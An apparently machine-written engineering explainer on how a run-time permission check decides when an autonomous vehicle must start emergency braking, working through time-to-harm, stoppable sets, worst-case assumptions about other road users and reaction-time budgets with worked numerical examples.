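# Time-to-harm and forward invariance: how a permission check decides when an autonomous vehicle must start emergency braking

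## What a permission check is and where it sits

A permission check is a component of an autonomous machine that examines each action before the machine carries it out, and then allows, changes or refuses it. In an automated car, it sits between the driving controller and the hardware: the brakes, motors and steering. The driving controller takes in sensor data and proposes what to do next, such as holding the speed, steering a little left or accelerating. Every command from the controller must pass through the check to reach the hardware. When the check refuses a command, the car carries out a fallback manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop.

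This arrangement makes sense because stopping in time is much simpler than driving well. Driving controllers are often neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and nobody can read through such a network and establish that it will never accelerate towards a stopped lorry. Working out whether a car at a given speed can stop within a given distance takes only a few lines of arithmetic. If the check does that arithmetic correctly, and its assumptions about the car and the road hold, we don't need to rely on the driving controller to conclude that the car will not hit the lorry.

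Control engineers have several names for this design, including run time assurance, the term Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial for engineers. The mechanism receives the machine's current condition and the controller's command, and outputs the command that goes to the hardware. It must keep the machine within its safety limits and, subject to that, stay as close as possible to the controller's command. Because the mechanism uses no knowledge of how the controller works, a manufacturer can retrain or replace the controller without verifying the mechanism again. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run time assurance is meant to add confidence, not to excuse putting a controller on the road that nobody had confidence in already.

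Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, prefer the term safety filter and divide the device further, into three parts. A monitor checks whether the proposed action preserves safety, an intervention scheme overrides the action if it does not, and a fallback policy supplies the replacement. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, point out that an alarm prevents nothing unless some component has the authority to intervene.

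*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement on the experimental vehicle of the Munich Mobility Research Campus. The main system is a high-performance computer with a camera, radar and a roof-mounted LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It plans the path and commands the steering and the powertrain. A small embedded computer runs beside it, has its own LiDAR mounted low at the front, and can apply the service brake independently. The main system sends its planned path to the small computer, which returns a warning or a demand to brake.

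This is a looser arrangement than a check through which every command must pass, since the small computer can brake the car but cannot reduce an acceleration command. The engineers gain a second sensor. The roof LiDAR can miss an object close to the bumper, and a check that relied on it alone would miss the same object. The evidence for the braking rule comes from simulations at 3 to 30 km/h, so it covers only low-speed driving.

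Permission checks resemble several older safety systems. On the railways, a movement authority is permission for a train to run up to a given point on the line, and on-board equipment can apply the brakes if the train is about to overrun it. In aircraft, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolls the wings level and pulls up when a crash is imminent. Hobbs and colleagues recount how it did this in May 2016 for an F-16 whose student pilot had passed out over Arizona. Cars have automatic emergency braking, which EU legislation, as cited in *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021), defines as sensors and a control module that detect a potential collision and brake to avoid or mitigate it. Under this definition, emergency braking partly succeeds if it only makes a crash slower, whereas a permission check fails if the car touches the obstacle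 at all.

### State, model and disturbance

To predict whether a car can stop, the check needs a description of the car's current situation and a rule for how that situation changes.

The state is the set of numbers that, together with the commands, determines what happens next. For a car heading straight at an obstacle, the gap d between bumper and obstacle and the speed v are enough. More complex problems need more numbers. Wang and colleagues use a car on a race track as their running example, with a state of five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn.

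The rule is the model. For the two-number car it is short. The gap shrinks at a rate equal to the speed, and the speed changes at a rate equal to the acceleration a:

d′ = −v, v′ = a

where the dash means "rate of change". No real car obeys this exactly. Hobbs and colleagues are blunt about the consequence: when a machine deviates significantly from its model, the guarantees derived from the model are invalid. One remedy they describe is to build the deviation into the model, so that it yields a range of possible futures instead of a single one.

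The disturbance is anything outside the check's control that moves the car or the obstacle within that range. It includes other road users' movements, wind and the slope of the road. It also includes the driving controller's own commands. The check can refuse a command instantly, but brakes take time to act, and until they do the car may still be carrying out the controller's last command. The check therefore has to allow for the worst command the controller could give within known limits, just as it allows for the worst wind.

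This assumption is pessimistic about a good controller, which would hardly ever speed up towards an obstacle, but it lets the check work without any knowledge of the controller. Road-safety modelling already uses it. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) includes a safe-distance rule which assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates as hard as it can for the whole reaction time and then brakes moderately.

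### Why the last moment to brake comes before contact

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. A test for contact would find nothing wrong, but the car will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and no brakes can stop it in two feet. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic difficulty of safety-critical control is that an action can break no rule now and still lead to a state from which nobody can prevent failure. A useful check must therefore refuse an action well before anything bad happens, and calculating how early requires the stopping distance.

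Suppose the brakes slow the car at a steady rate b, in metres per second per second. The speed drops by b every second, so a car that starts at speed v takes v/b seconds to come to rest. Because the speed falls evenly from v to zero, its average over that time is v/2. Distance is average speed multiplied by time:

stopping distance = (v/2) × (v/b) = v²/(2b)

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so doubling a car's speed quadruples the distance, while halving its braking strength doubles it.

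A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road, with a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead. Its guaranteed braking, the minimum deceleration its designers assume it will reach, is 6 m/s². The driving controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² until the brakes act. For now, harm means touching the obstacle. Braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 3.3 seconds at an average of 10 m/s, so the stopping distance is 33.3 m, which leaves 26.7 m to spare.

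The value of b needs scrutiny because the rest of the check depends on it. Pan and colleagues assume 7.5 m/s² in their simulations. At 20 m/s, that would cut the stopping distance to 26.7 m, so the check would let the car come 6.7 m closer before intervening than it would with b set to 6 m/s². If the road then allowed only 6 m/s², the car would reach the obstacle at almost 9 m/s. The value must therefore be a braking rate the car can count on in poor conditions, not the best it manages on a dry test track.

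If the car holds its 20 m/s, it uses up the spare 26.7 m in 1.33 seconds. Contact would come only after 3 seconds. For the 1.67 seconds in between, the car is driving along an empty stretch of road, has touched nothing, and can no longer stop in time. The moment at which that stretch begins is the point of no return. (Swerving might still save the car, but a check that knows only the gap and the speed has no way of establishing that the next lane is free, so the example leaves steering out.)

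Pan and colleagues define a related term, time-to-brake, as the longest delay after which full braking still avoids the collision. They also use the brake threat number, which is the deceleration the car needs from now on to avoid the collision divided by the deceleration it has available. In the example, the car needs v²/(2d) = 400/120 = 3.33 m/s² and has 6 m/s² available, so the number is 0.56. The number rises as the gap closes, and once it exceeds 1, braking alone cannot prevent contact. *Dual Stress* (2026), a paper on monitoring robot navigation, sets the last-feasible-brake deadline at the last time step before the number exceeds 1.

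These measures typically project the current motion forward. Time-to-harm is stricter because it is the shortest time in which any allowed disturbance could bring the car to the point of no return if the proposed action continues. For the car in the example, that means including the 2 m/s² of possible acceleration, which makes 1.33 seconds too long.

Geometrically, the states from which guaranteed braking avoids the collision form the stoppable set. It contains every pair of gap and speed for which the gap is at least v²/(2b), including the car at 60 m and 20 m/s. A designer wants to prove that a car that starts in this set never leaves it, a property called forward invariance.

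### Runtime action authorization

Interest in such checks has grown as neural networks have begun to move robots directly. A vision-language-action model, for instance, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review, uses the term "runtime action authorization" for the decision whether to allow such a movement. The decision function takes the proposed action, the estimated state, the constraints in force and evidence such as sensor health, and returns one of five outcomes: authorize, modify, block, fallback or escalate.

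Or's central claim is that the probability a model assigns to an action does not show that the action is safe. A network can output a movement with high confidence based on a wrong map. He reviews eleven bodies of research and concludes that none of them alone supplies a complete boundary between a learned model and the hardware. He is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this field, so he has a commercial interest in readers agreeing that something is missing. He does grant that most of the techniques exist and that the field lacks a common way to combine them. Gao and colleagues, who are mostly university researchers, also describe a learned policy that proposes actions and an independent mechanism that authorizes them. They add that permission for each batch of proposed actions should expire after a limited time, and that the robot must not execute the batch after that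 without a new check.

The five outcomes are not equally useful for the car at 20 m/s. Authorizing lets the command through, and modifying might cut an acceleration of 2 m/s² to zero. Blocking alone does very little, because a car that receives no new command keeps rolling towards the obstacle at close to 20 m/s, so blocking has to come with a fallback, which here means braking. Escalating, or handing the decision to a human, is sensible for a stationary robot but close to useless when only about a second is left.

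Or's worked example is a warehouse robot that receives the instruction to drive to a pallet. It moves at 1.2 m/s, takes 0.25 seconds to perceive and react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and has to keep a margin of 0.2 m. The distance it needs is

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m

In this illustrative example, something blocks part of the sensors' view, and the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor. The check should withhold permission, however plausible the movement looks and however confident the model is. Without a margin, the robot would need 0.75 m and would stop with 5 cm to spare, so the check refuses only because the designer added a 0.2 m margin.

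Or also describes how the check could fail here without anyone noticing. The robot's map is out of date and shows the aisle as clear. A filter that screens instructions passes the command to drive to a pallet, and the low-level controller accepts the speed because it treats the old map as accurate. The formula would have given the right answer with the correct clearance, but nothing tested whether the clearance was correct. A check that reads the same map as the controller has the same error, which is a good reason for the separate LiDAR on the Munich car.

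The warehouse sum compares distances, but one can just as well compare times. Take the 0.45 m of braking and the 0.2 m margin from the 0.8 m of clear floor, and 0.15 m remains. At 1.2 m/s the robot covers that in 0.125 seconds, and it needs 0.25 seconds to react. In general form, the check may let an action through only if

time-to-harm > reaction budget

where the reaction budget is the longest time that can pass between the event that calls for braking and the moment when the guaranteed braking force is acting. Time is the more convenient currency for a car, because delays in sensors, computers and brakes are all times, and because the distance covered during a delay depends on what the driving controller does in the meantime. Suppose it uses the full 2 m/s² it is allowed. After one second the car has covered 21 m and is moving at 22 m/s. It now needs 40.3 m to stop and has 39 m left. Time-to-harm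 in the example is therefore a little under one second, and everything from noticing the obstacle to full braking has to fit inside it.

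## Defining harm and the worst case to assume

The figure of just under one second depends on what the designer counts as harm and what they assume might go wrong before the brakes act. With other choices that engineers also make, the same car in the same place has 3 seconds.

### The definition

Time-to-harm is the smallest time, over all allowed disturbances, at which the state leaves the stoppable set while the proposed action continues. In symbols:

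T(x₀, u) = min over all w in W of ( the first t ≥ 0 at which x(t; x₀, u, w) lies outside S )

- x₀ is the state now. For the example car it is a gap of 60 m and a speed of 20 m/s.
- u is the proposed action, here "keep driving along this lane".
- w is one complete history of the disturbance from now on, such as "the controller accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout" or "the controller coasts for half a second and then accelerates".
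- W is the set of all the histories the designer allows for.
- x(t; x₀, u, w) is the state after t seconds if the car starts from x₀, carries on with u and meets w.
- S is the stoppable set: the states whose gap is at least the stopping distance v²/(2b).

The part in brackets gives the moment at which one particular history takes the car out of S. The minimum then picks the history that does so soonest. If no history ever does, T is infinite. (Strictly, the minimum should be an infimum, since a car exactly on the boundary of S can still stop.)

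For the example car, the soonest exit comes from full acceleration all the way, which takes it out of S after 0.95 seconds.

T depends on the action as well as the state. If the proposed action is to brake gently at 2 m/s², and the hardware reliably maintains that braking, T for the same car is 2.25 seconds. With steady braking of 3.33 m/s² or more, the car never leaves S, and T is infinite.

The sensors do not measure x₀ exactly either. A conservative rule described by Or authorizes an action only if the constraints hold for every state in an uncertainty set around the estimate. Suppose the gap could be 2 m shorter than measured and the speed 0.5 m/s higher. The check should then start from 58 m and 20.5 m/s, which reduces time-to-harm from 0.95 to 0.81 seconds.

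### Why the proposed action has to run on

The definition assumes that the car carries on with a bad action, even though the check exists to interrupt it, because the time-to-harm would always be infinity if the car could respond at once and in the best way. If the example car brakes at 6 m/s² from the first instant, every metre it travels shortens both the gap and the remaining stopping distance by a metre. The car therefore keeps its 26.7 m to spare until it stops, and never leaves S.

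The same holds for every other state in S, because S is defined as the set of states from which guaranteed braking works. If time-to-harm were calculated assuming a perfect response, it would be infinite everywhere inside S and zero everywhere outside it, so the designer could not use it to work out how quickly the brakes must act. Inside S, time-to-harm is finite only if the response is missing, and it is missing at first because sensors, computers and brakes all take time to act.

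Other fields also assume a fixed response, for the same reason. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) defines an adversarial time-to-collision between two agents, in which one applies no control while the other chases it at maximum acceleration and speed. In computer security, *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long a machine can stay safe while an attacker controls its commands or while its controller restarts. In one design, the controller spends at most two control cycles under the attacker's command and two more recovering, so the machine is safe if it can physically tolerate four such cycles. The same worst case applies to an untrusted driving controller, which could also send any command within the hardware's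 limits.

### Contact or the point of no return

"Irreversible collision" can mean contact itself or the moment when contact becomes unavoidable. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies "irreversible" to the loss itself, meaning a loss the vehicle cannot recover from within a short time, typically because of permanent damage. Injury and property damage are irreversible in this sense, while a minor traffic violation or a pedestrian's discomfort is reversible.

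That distinction is useful for deciding what a check should prevent, but it would end time-to-harm too late, at contact. The 1.67 seconds before contact, when the example car can no longer stop, would then count as available time. Time-to-harm therefore ends at the point of no return, and the check can compare it directly with the reaction budget.

A designer who prefers to count to contact can do so, but must then add something to the reaction budget. The addition is the time the car would take, unbraked, to cross its own stopping distance. At a steady speed v that is

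(v²/(2b)) ÷ v = v/(2b)

or 1.67 seconds at 20 m/s. This is half the time the stop itself takes, because a braking car covers the distance at half its initial speed on average. The addition also grows with speed, from 0.83 seconds at 10 m/s to 2.5 seconds at 30 m/s, so no single budget fits both a town street and a motorway.

Without the addition, the check would measure only the time to contact. With a reaction budget of one second, it would give permission until one second before impact, and the brakes would engage only at the moment of contact.

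### Certain collisions and lost guarantees

A car that has passed its point of no return may still avoid a collision. The example car, travelling at 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, is outside the stoppable set because it needs 33.3 m to stop at the guaranteed deceleration of 6 m/s². But if the road is dry and the brakes deliver 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m. The car might also swerve, or the obstacle might move.

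In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama define an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. Their definition accounts for the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles. LaValle explains in *The region of inevitable collision* that the set of these states is almost the same as the obstacle itself at low speed and grows greatly as the speed rises.

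In an inevitable collision state, every action the car could take ends in a collision. A car outside the stoppable set is not guaranteed to avoid a collision, because at least one disturbance the designer allows for, or braking at only the guaranteed minimum rate, would cause one. Every inevitable collision state is therefore outside the stoppable set, but many states outside the stoppable set are not inevitable collision states. For example, on a straight road that allows braking at 8 m/s², with no room to swerve, a car at 20 m/s is outside the stoppable set but can still stop in time when its gap is from 25 m to 33.3 m.

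A permission check has to refuse actions that lead into the larger set, because a limit at 25 m would rely on dry-road braking that the car cannot count on. The smaller set also has a practical problem. Pek and Althoff point out in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that finding inevitable collision states takes heavy computation, and that most methods can handle only one predicted trajectory for each road user while the car is driving. A state that is safe under that prediction may be unsafe if the road user moves differently.

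The smaller set is the right one for deciding whether to blame a driver. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into the path of learned driving models, marks a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the car's path could have prevented it within four seconds. The label applies only at the shortest look-ahead time, half a second, where it covers 22% of the samples in one of the benchmark's datasets and 28% in the other. A benchmark that excuses failures should assume strong brakes so that it excuses few, while a check that grants permission should assume weak brakes.

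The set of states to avoid can also be too broad. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers* calls a state hazardous if it involves a potential source of harm with any nonzero likelihood of leading to a loss. Almost every moving car is in such a state, so a permission check that ruled out all hazardous states would almost never let the car drive.

### Other names for the same idea

Time-to-harm is not an established standard term. The nearest standardised quantity is the fault tolerant time interval in ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can record the start of this interval definitively but judge its end subjectively. In the paper's example, ending the interval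 at contact rather than at the point of no return changes its length by about 1.7 seconds. The paper proposes replacing this judgement with a calculated measure of collision hazard. Time-to-harm also differs from the ISO interval because it is measured from the present, even without a fault.

*Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026) catalogues 43 measures of how dangerous a traffic situation is. Time-to-collision is the time until two road users touch if both move as a simple model predicts. Worst-time-to-collision is the shortest such time over all the trajectories available to both. Time-to-react extends time-to-brake to manoeuvres that may also include steering and accelerating away, and uses the latest moment at which at least one of them still avoids the collision.

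The table below shows the results for the example car. The time-to-react row assumes that the next lane is free and that the car needs to move 2 m sideways, which takes 0.82 seconds at 6 m/s².

| Name | Until the clock stops, the car | The clock stops when | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | holds 20 m/s | the car touches the obstacle | 3.00 s |
| Worst-time-to-collision | accelerates at 2 m/s² | the car touches the obstacle | 2.65 s |
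| Time-to-react | holds 20 m/s | neither braking nor steering would help | 2.18 s |
| Time-to-brake, last-feasible-brake deadline | holds 20 m/s | braking would no longer help | 1.33 s |
| Critical time, time-to-harm | accelerates at 2 m/s² | the car leaves the stoppable set | 0.95 s |

The values are all correct, but they differ by a factor of three. When a supplier quotes "two seconds to collision", the car may already be unable to stop in time.

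Critical time, a measure from control engineering, is the closest formal match to time-to-harm. Perodou, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Critical-time metric for risk analysis against sharp input anomalies*, define it as the longest period over which a system stays in its safety set after an attack or a fault. The system must stay in the set for that long from every possible starting state, under every anomaly in a given class and every disturbance. If the safety set is the stoppable set and the anomaly is a controller that accelerates as hard as it can, critical time equals time-to-harm, except that critical time is counted in discrete steps. The paper's algorithm underestimates critical time, which errs on the safe side. Perodou and colleagues tested it on a model of four connected water tanks, not on a vehicle.

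Pek and Althoff's version of time-to-react is also close to time-to-harm. It is the longest time the vehicle can stay on its current trajectory and still be guaranteed an evasive manoeuvre, whatever other road users do within the assumed limits on their motion. Unlike time-to-harm, it relies on the vehicle following its planned trajectory until then. It also counts steering as an escape, which usually needs less distance than braking at higher speeds.

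Two further terms depend on predictions. *The Safety Shell* (2023) finds the last safe intervention time by splicing an escape manoeuvre onto the planned trajectory at later and later moments, and keeping the latest moment for which the predicted risk stays under a threshold. The result depends on that threshold and on the accuracy of the predictions. *Dual Stress* uses its last-feasible-brake deadline to grade alarms, counting an alarm as actionable only if it comes at least 0.1 seconds before the deadline. In a permission check, that 0.1 seconds would be a very short reaction budget.

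Emergency braking systems use time-to-brake as a trigger. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) describes a system that avoids needless braking by waiting until the distance to the crash falls to the stopping distance. Waiting that long makes sense when a human driver may still respond. A permission check has to act one reaction budget earlier, unless the stopping distance already includes that delay.

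### Choosing the bounds

So far we have treated the set W as given, but someone has to choose it, and that choice can matter more than the rest of the design.

The first worst-case assumption is how hard the vehicle in front may brake. Suppose the example car follows another at 20 m/s and holds its speed during a one-second reaction time. It travels 20 m before its brakes act and 33.3 m afterwards. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 20 m, so the gap has to be at least 33.3 m. If the designer assumes that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s², a gap of 20 m is enough. But if the car in front then brakes at 10 m/s², the follower hits it at 12.6 m/s, or about 45 km/h, even though the check's arithmetic was correct.

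The opposite extreme is to assume that the car in front could stop instantly. The required gap becomes 53.3 m, or 2.7 seconds of driving. Westhofen lists 1.8 seconds as the recommended gap in Germany and 0.9 seconds as the point at which fines start. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap of 2.7 seconds, and the check would keep making the vehicle brake to restore it.

Hidden pedestrians are harder to account for. Somebody might be standing behind a van parked beside the road, 2 m from the car's path. The car is safe if it can stop before the point where the pedestrian would enter its path, or get past that point before the pedestrian arrives. Ignoring the reaction delay and the car's length, a car with speed v and braking deceleration b can always do one or the other only if its stopping distance v²/(2b) is no more than vt, where t is the time the pedestrian needs to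 reach the path. This means that v must be no more than 2bt.

In a presentation of its research on road users, the engineering body IEEE (2022) lists pedestrian speeds from earlier studies. They include an average of 1.5 m/s for walking, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for a jaywalker, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for somebody running, which is about the peak speed of a champion sprinter. With b at 6 m/s², the car may pass the van at

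- 16 m/s (58 km/h) if the designer assumes a walker,
- 5.2 m/s (19 km/h) if the designer assumes the fast jaywalker,
- 1.9 m/s (7 km/h) if the designer assumes the sprinter.

A real reaction delay lowers all three. They use the same van, brakes and formula and differ only in the assumed pedestrian.

Road grip limits how much braking the car can guarantee. At 4 m/s², the example car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s and has 10 m to spare. At 1 m/s², a plausible value for ice, it needs 200 m. Assuming ice all year round would limit the car to 11 m/s whenever it could see only 60 m ahead, but without that assumption the guarantee fails on icy roads unless the car can detect the ice or stays off the road in winter.

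### What IEEE 2846 settles

The main attempt to standardise these choices is IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. It concerns the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, which IEEE's January 2022 presentation defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". According to the presentation, a driver following another car does not usually plan for it to suddenly brake as hard as theoretically possible, and an automated car need not do so either.

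The working group considered common scenarios: following another vehicle, driving beside one or between two, meeting oncoming traffic, approaching a pedestrian who is crossing, and negotiating an intersection with or without a blocked view. For each scenario and type of road user, it identified the properties of motion that need a bound for safety. When the automated car follows another road user, the designer must assume a maximum braking rate for the one in front. When somebody follows the automated car, the designer must assume a maximum acceleration, a minimum braking rate and a maximum reaction time for the follower. The last two bounds assume that the driver behind has a basic level of competence.

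The presentation gives the bounds as symbols without numbers. For example, the braking of the car in front must have a limit, but the presentation doesn't specify whether that limit is 6 or 10 m/s². Two designers can therefore follow the same standard and build checks that give different answers about whether a 25 m gap is safe. IEEE (2024), a separate recommended practice issued later, provides approaches for choosing and validating the values.

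IEEE's presentation cites a German rule that allows an automated car to assume that vehicles in front decelerate at no more than 10 m/s². It also cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping that classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but this threshold applies only to the automated car's own braking. According to the presentation, these were the only such assumptions in regulation at the time.

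According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, errors in perception and prediction are also outside the standard's scope, and the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios. The designer has to find a bound for road grip elsewhere, because grip is not the behaviour of a road user.

### The dispute over how bad a worst case to assume

Jack Weast, an Intel Fellow who helped develop the standard, argued against harsh bounds in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. He said the group had to give up the idea of perfect safety because it would limit automated cars to 5 miles per hour or less, or keep them off the road altogether. The example of the sprinter behind the van supports his figure, since 1.9 m/s is a little over 4 miles per hour. He also argued that automated cars could save millions of lives, but only if they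 are on the road. Intel owned the driving-technology company Mobileye, whose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules turn such bounds into minimum distances, so his employer had a stake in the outcome.

Some measurements suggest that harsh worst-case bounds lead to more false alarms. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) compares several monitors that raise an alarm when a car's perception errors create a risk of collision. One monitor, which uses a precomputed table of worst cases, caught a high share of the actual collisions, about as many as the paper's own method. But it had the lowest precision, meaning the smallest share of alarms that preceded a collision. Westhofen similarly rates worst-time-to-collision as having almost maximal sensitivity and low specificity.

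These figures overstate the problem for a permission check, though, because they count an alarm as false whenever no collision followed, even if one was possible. A check that refuses to let a car pass a van at 50 km/h is not mistaken merely because nobody was behind the van that day. The figures do show how often a check with harsh bounds would interrupt ordinary driving.

One objection to mild bounds is that they depend on which events count as "credible". Most drivers will never meet an event that happens once in a million kilometres, but a fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 50,000 km a year would meet it 50 times a year. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" sets no rate below which an event stops being credible, so a manufacturer can choose one that suits its product.

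Traffic law offers one way to limit which behaviors of other drivers the check must consider. Pek and Althoff assume, among other things, that nobody reverses in a lane, that nobody changes into a lane of oncoming traffic and that a vehicle does not accelerate while somebody overtakes it. These assumptions rule out enough possible futures that the automated vehicle can still drive. If another driver causes a collision by breaking the rules, they argue, the automated vehicle would not be accountable. That is a reasonable basis for assigning blame, but it does not guarantee that no collision occurs, which a passenger may care about more. Pek and Althoff do allow a designer to drop an assumption when somebody violates it, which makes the safe set smaller.

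Some roboticists weaken the guarantee instead of the assumptions. Since another vehicle can always drive into a stationary one, they guarantee only that their robot will be at rest when an inevitable collision happens. In the example of the parked van, the car must drive slowly enough to stop within the visible distance, but someone sprinting could still run into its side.

Aircraft engineers instead asked how early an intervention can come before it annoys the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe this approach for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. "Time available" is zero at the moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground. A 1995 study measured when pilots themselves felt that an aggressive recovery should begin. From this the engineers set a criterion of 1.5 seconds, so a recovery that starts with less time available than that does not count as a nuisance. This test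 doesn't require agreement on how likely a sprinter is. But it leaves a narrow window, because the system also has to start early enough for the recovery to work, and every delay between the sensors and the control surfaces uses up part of the 1.5 seconds.

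## Adding up the worst-case reaction time

The worst-case reaction time, from the event that calls for braking to full braking force, must not exceed the example car's time-to-harm of 0.95 seconds. Suppose a crate has just fallen off a lorry 60 m ahead.

### From the event to the braking force

The first delay is the age of the sensor reading. A LiDAR that scans the road ten times a second may pass over the spot just before the crate lands and not scan it again for 0.10 seconds. Perception software then takes another 0.10 seconds, in this example, to compute a gap and a speed from the scan. If the check runs only when the driving controller sends a new proposal, this second delay must also include planning time.

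Computing the check and sending the brake command together take 0.05 seconds. The brakes then need 0.25 seconds to build up force. The check also runs on its own timer, ten times a second. If data about the crate arrives just after one check has read its inputs, it waits a full 0.10 seconds for the next.

| Stage | Longest delay | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the sensor reading | 0.10 s | 2 m |
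| Perception and planning | 0.10 s | 2 m |
| The check and its transmission | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Brake build-up | 0.25 s | 5 m |
| One full checking period | 0.10 s | 2 m |
| Reaction budget | 0.60 s | 12 m |

These figures are illustrative, and a designer has to replace each with a bound for the actual vehicle. With these values, the check allows the car to continue, since 0.95 is more than 0.60. Each extra tenth of a second in the budget would make the check intervene about 2.7 m further from the obstacle. The car travels 2 m in that time, and the other 0.7 m covers the longer stopping distance in case it has sped up.

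The table cautiously counts the full 0.25 seconds of brake build-up as time without braking. If the braking force rose linearly, the car would lose 0.75 m/s in that time, as much as in 0.125 seconds of full braking. The budget could then shrink to about 0.48 seconds, but only if measurements on cold and worn brakes support that assumption.

The table's perception time is less conservative than its other entries, because it is based on the software recognising the crate from a single scan. If the software needs three scans, the budget grows to 0.80 seconds. The sensor errors in the previous section cut time-to-harm to 0.81 seconds, so the margin would be 0.01 seconds.

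### What real systems take

Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, divide the reaction time of an automated car into three parts: the wait for the next sensor frame, the running time of the software modules, and the time a frame waits while the computer finishes earlier work. They point out that "end-to-end latency", the figure engineers usually quote, leaves out the wait for the sensor. Their definition of reaction time ends at the driving decision, so the delay in the brakes must be added.

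In one set of measurements, Baidu's Apollo driving software had an average latency of 74 milliseconds and a worst case of 203. A redesign cut these to 52 and 124 milliseconds by handling urgent objects first and sharing out computing work better. The 0.10 seconds in the table would cover the original software's average latency, but its worst case would raise the budget to 0.70 seconds.

Liu and colleagues also delayed the control command in test scenarios until the car crashed, to find how much latency each scenario allowed. A car following another at 20 km/h with a 10 m gap could tolerate 622 milliseconds when the lead car braked suddenly. At 35 km/h with the same gap, it could tolerate 411 milliseconds. A car travelling at 25 km/h could tolerate only 160 milliseconds when a hidden road user cut in 3.9 m ahead.

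*COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CoSafe, that moves most of the check out of the car. A roadside computer gathers data by radio from nearby automated cars, looks for hazards such as collisions, and sends a safer path to any car that needs one. A switch in the car then replaces the car's own path with the safer one. The team tested CoSafe in the CARLA driving simulator, on servers with four graphics processors. A cycle in which CoSafe intervened took 80 milliseconds on average: 28 for perception, 2 for assessing hazards, 50 for choosing new paths and almost none for the switch. The seven driving systems it supervised averaged from 169 to 4,766 milliseconds per step.

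The team concludes that CoSafe adds no delay, because it runs in parallel with the driving systems and takes less time than any of them. But in the paper, each car also plans its path before uploading it. CoSafe can check a plan only after the car has made it, so its 80 milliseconds add to the planning time. The total also leaves out the radio link, and in a separate robustness test the team delayed the roadside computer's messages by 250 and 500 milliseconds. The timings come from simulation, and the team reports averages and 95th percentiles (the value that 95 runs in 100 stay below) instead of a worst case.

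A permission check needs its own timer. If it ran only when the slowest driving system made a proposal, a car at 20 m/s would travel about 95 m between checks.

### Why averages mislead

Liu and colleagues cite a report on commercial automated cars in which the average latency was 164 milliseconds and the tail latency reached 740 milliseconds. At 5.6 m/s, a car with the average latency can avoid an obstacle 5 m away, but with a latency of 740 milliseconds it needs 8.3 m. A car designed for the average latency would usually stop in time but would sometimes hit the obstacle.

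Running times have long tails because they depend on the scene and the hardware. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) lists the number of objects, the density of the laser points, and competition between programs for shared memory and processors as causes. The computer therefore tends to be slowest in heavy traffic, where a quick reaction matters most.

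The classical approach is to compute the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a program can run. On a simple processor, engineers can derive it by analysing the code. Yano and Azumi argue that on the processors that run neural networks, a single fixed bound is far too pessimistic, while the longest measured time plus a safety margin can still fall short of the true worst case. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues criticise industry's habit of adding something like a 50% buffer without knowing where the safety boundary lies. The permission check is much easier to bound than the perception software that feeds it, because it is a few lines of arithmetic on a small dedicated computer.

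A common compromise is to use high percentiles instead of true maxima. He, Wang and colleagues set the margins for delay, speed and distance this way in *DaVoS*, a proposed safety score for automated vehicles, and warn that margins chosen separately do not in general bound the combined effect. Likewise, the total reaction time can exceed the sum of the five stages' 99th percentiles, though never the sum of their true maxima. If each stage exceeds its 99th percentile once in a hundred cycles, the total could exceed the sum of the percentiles in up to 5% of cycles, which is as often as once every two seconds at ten checks a second.

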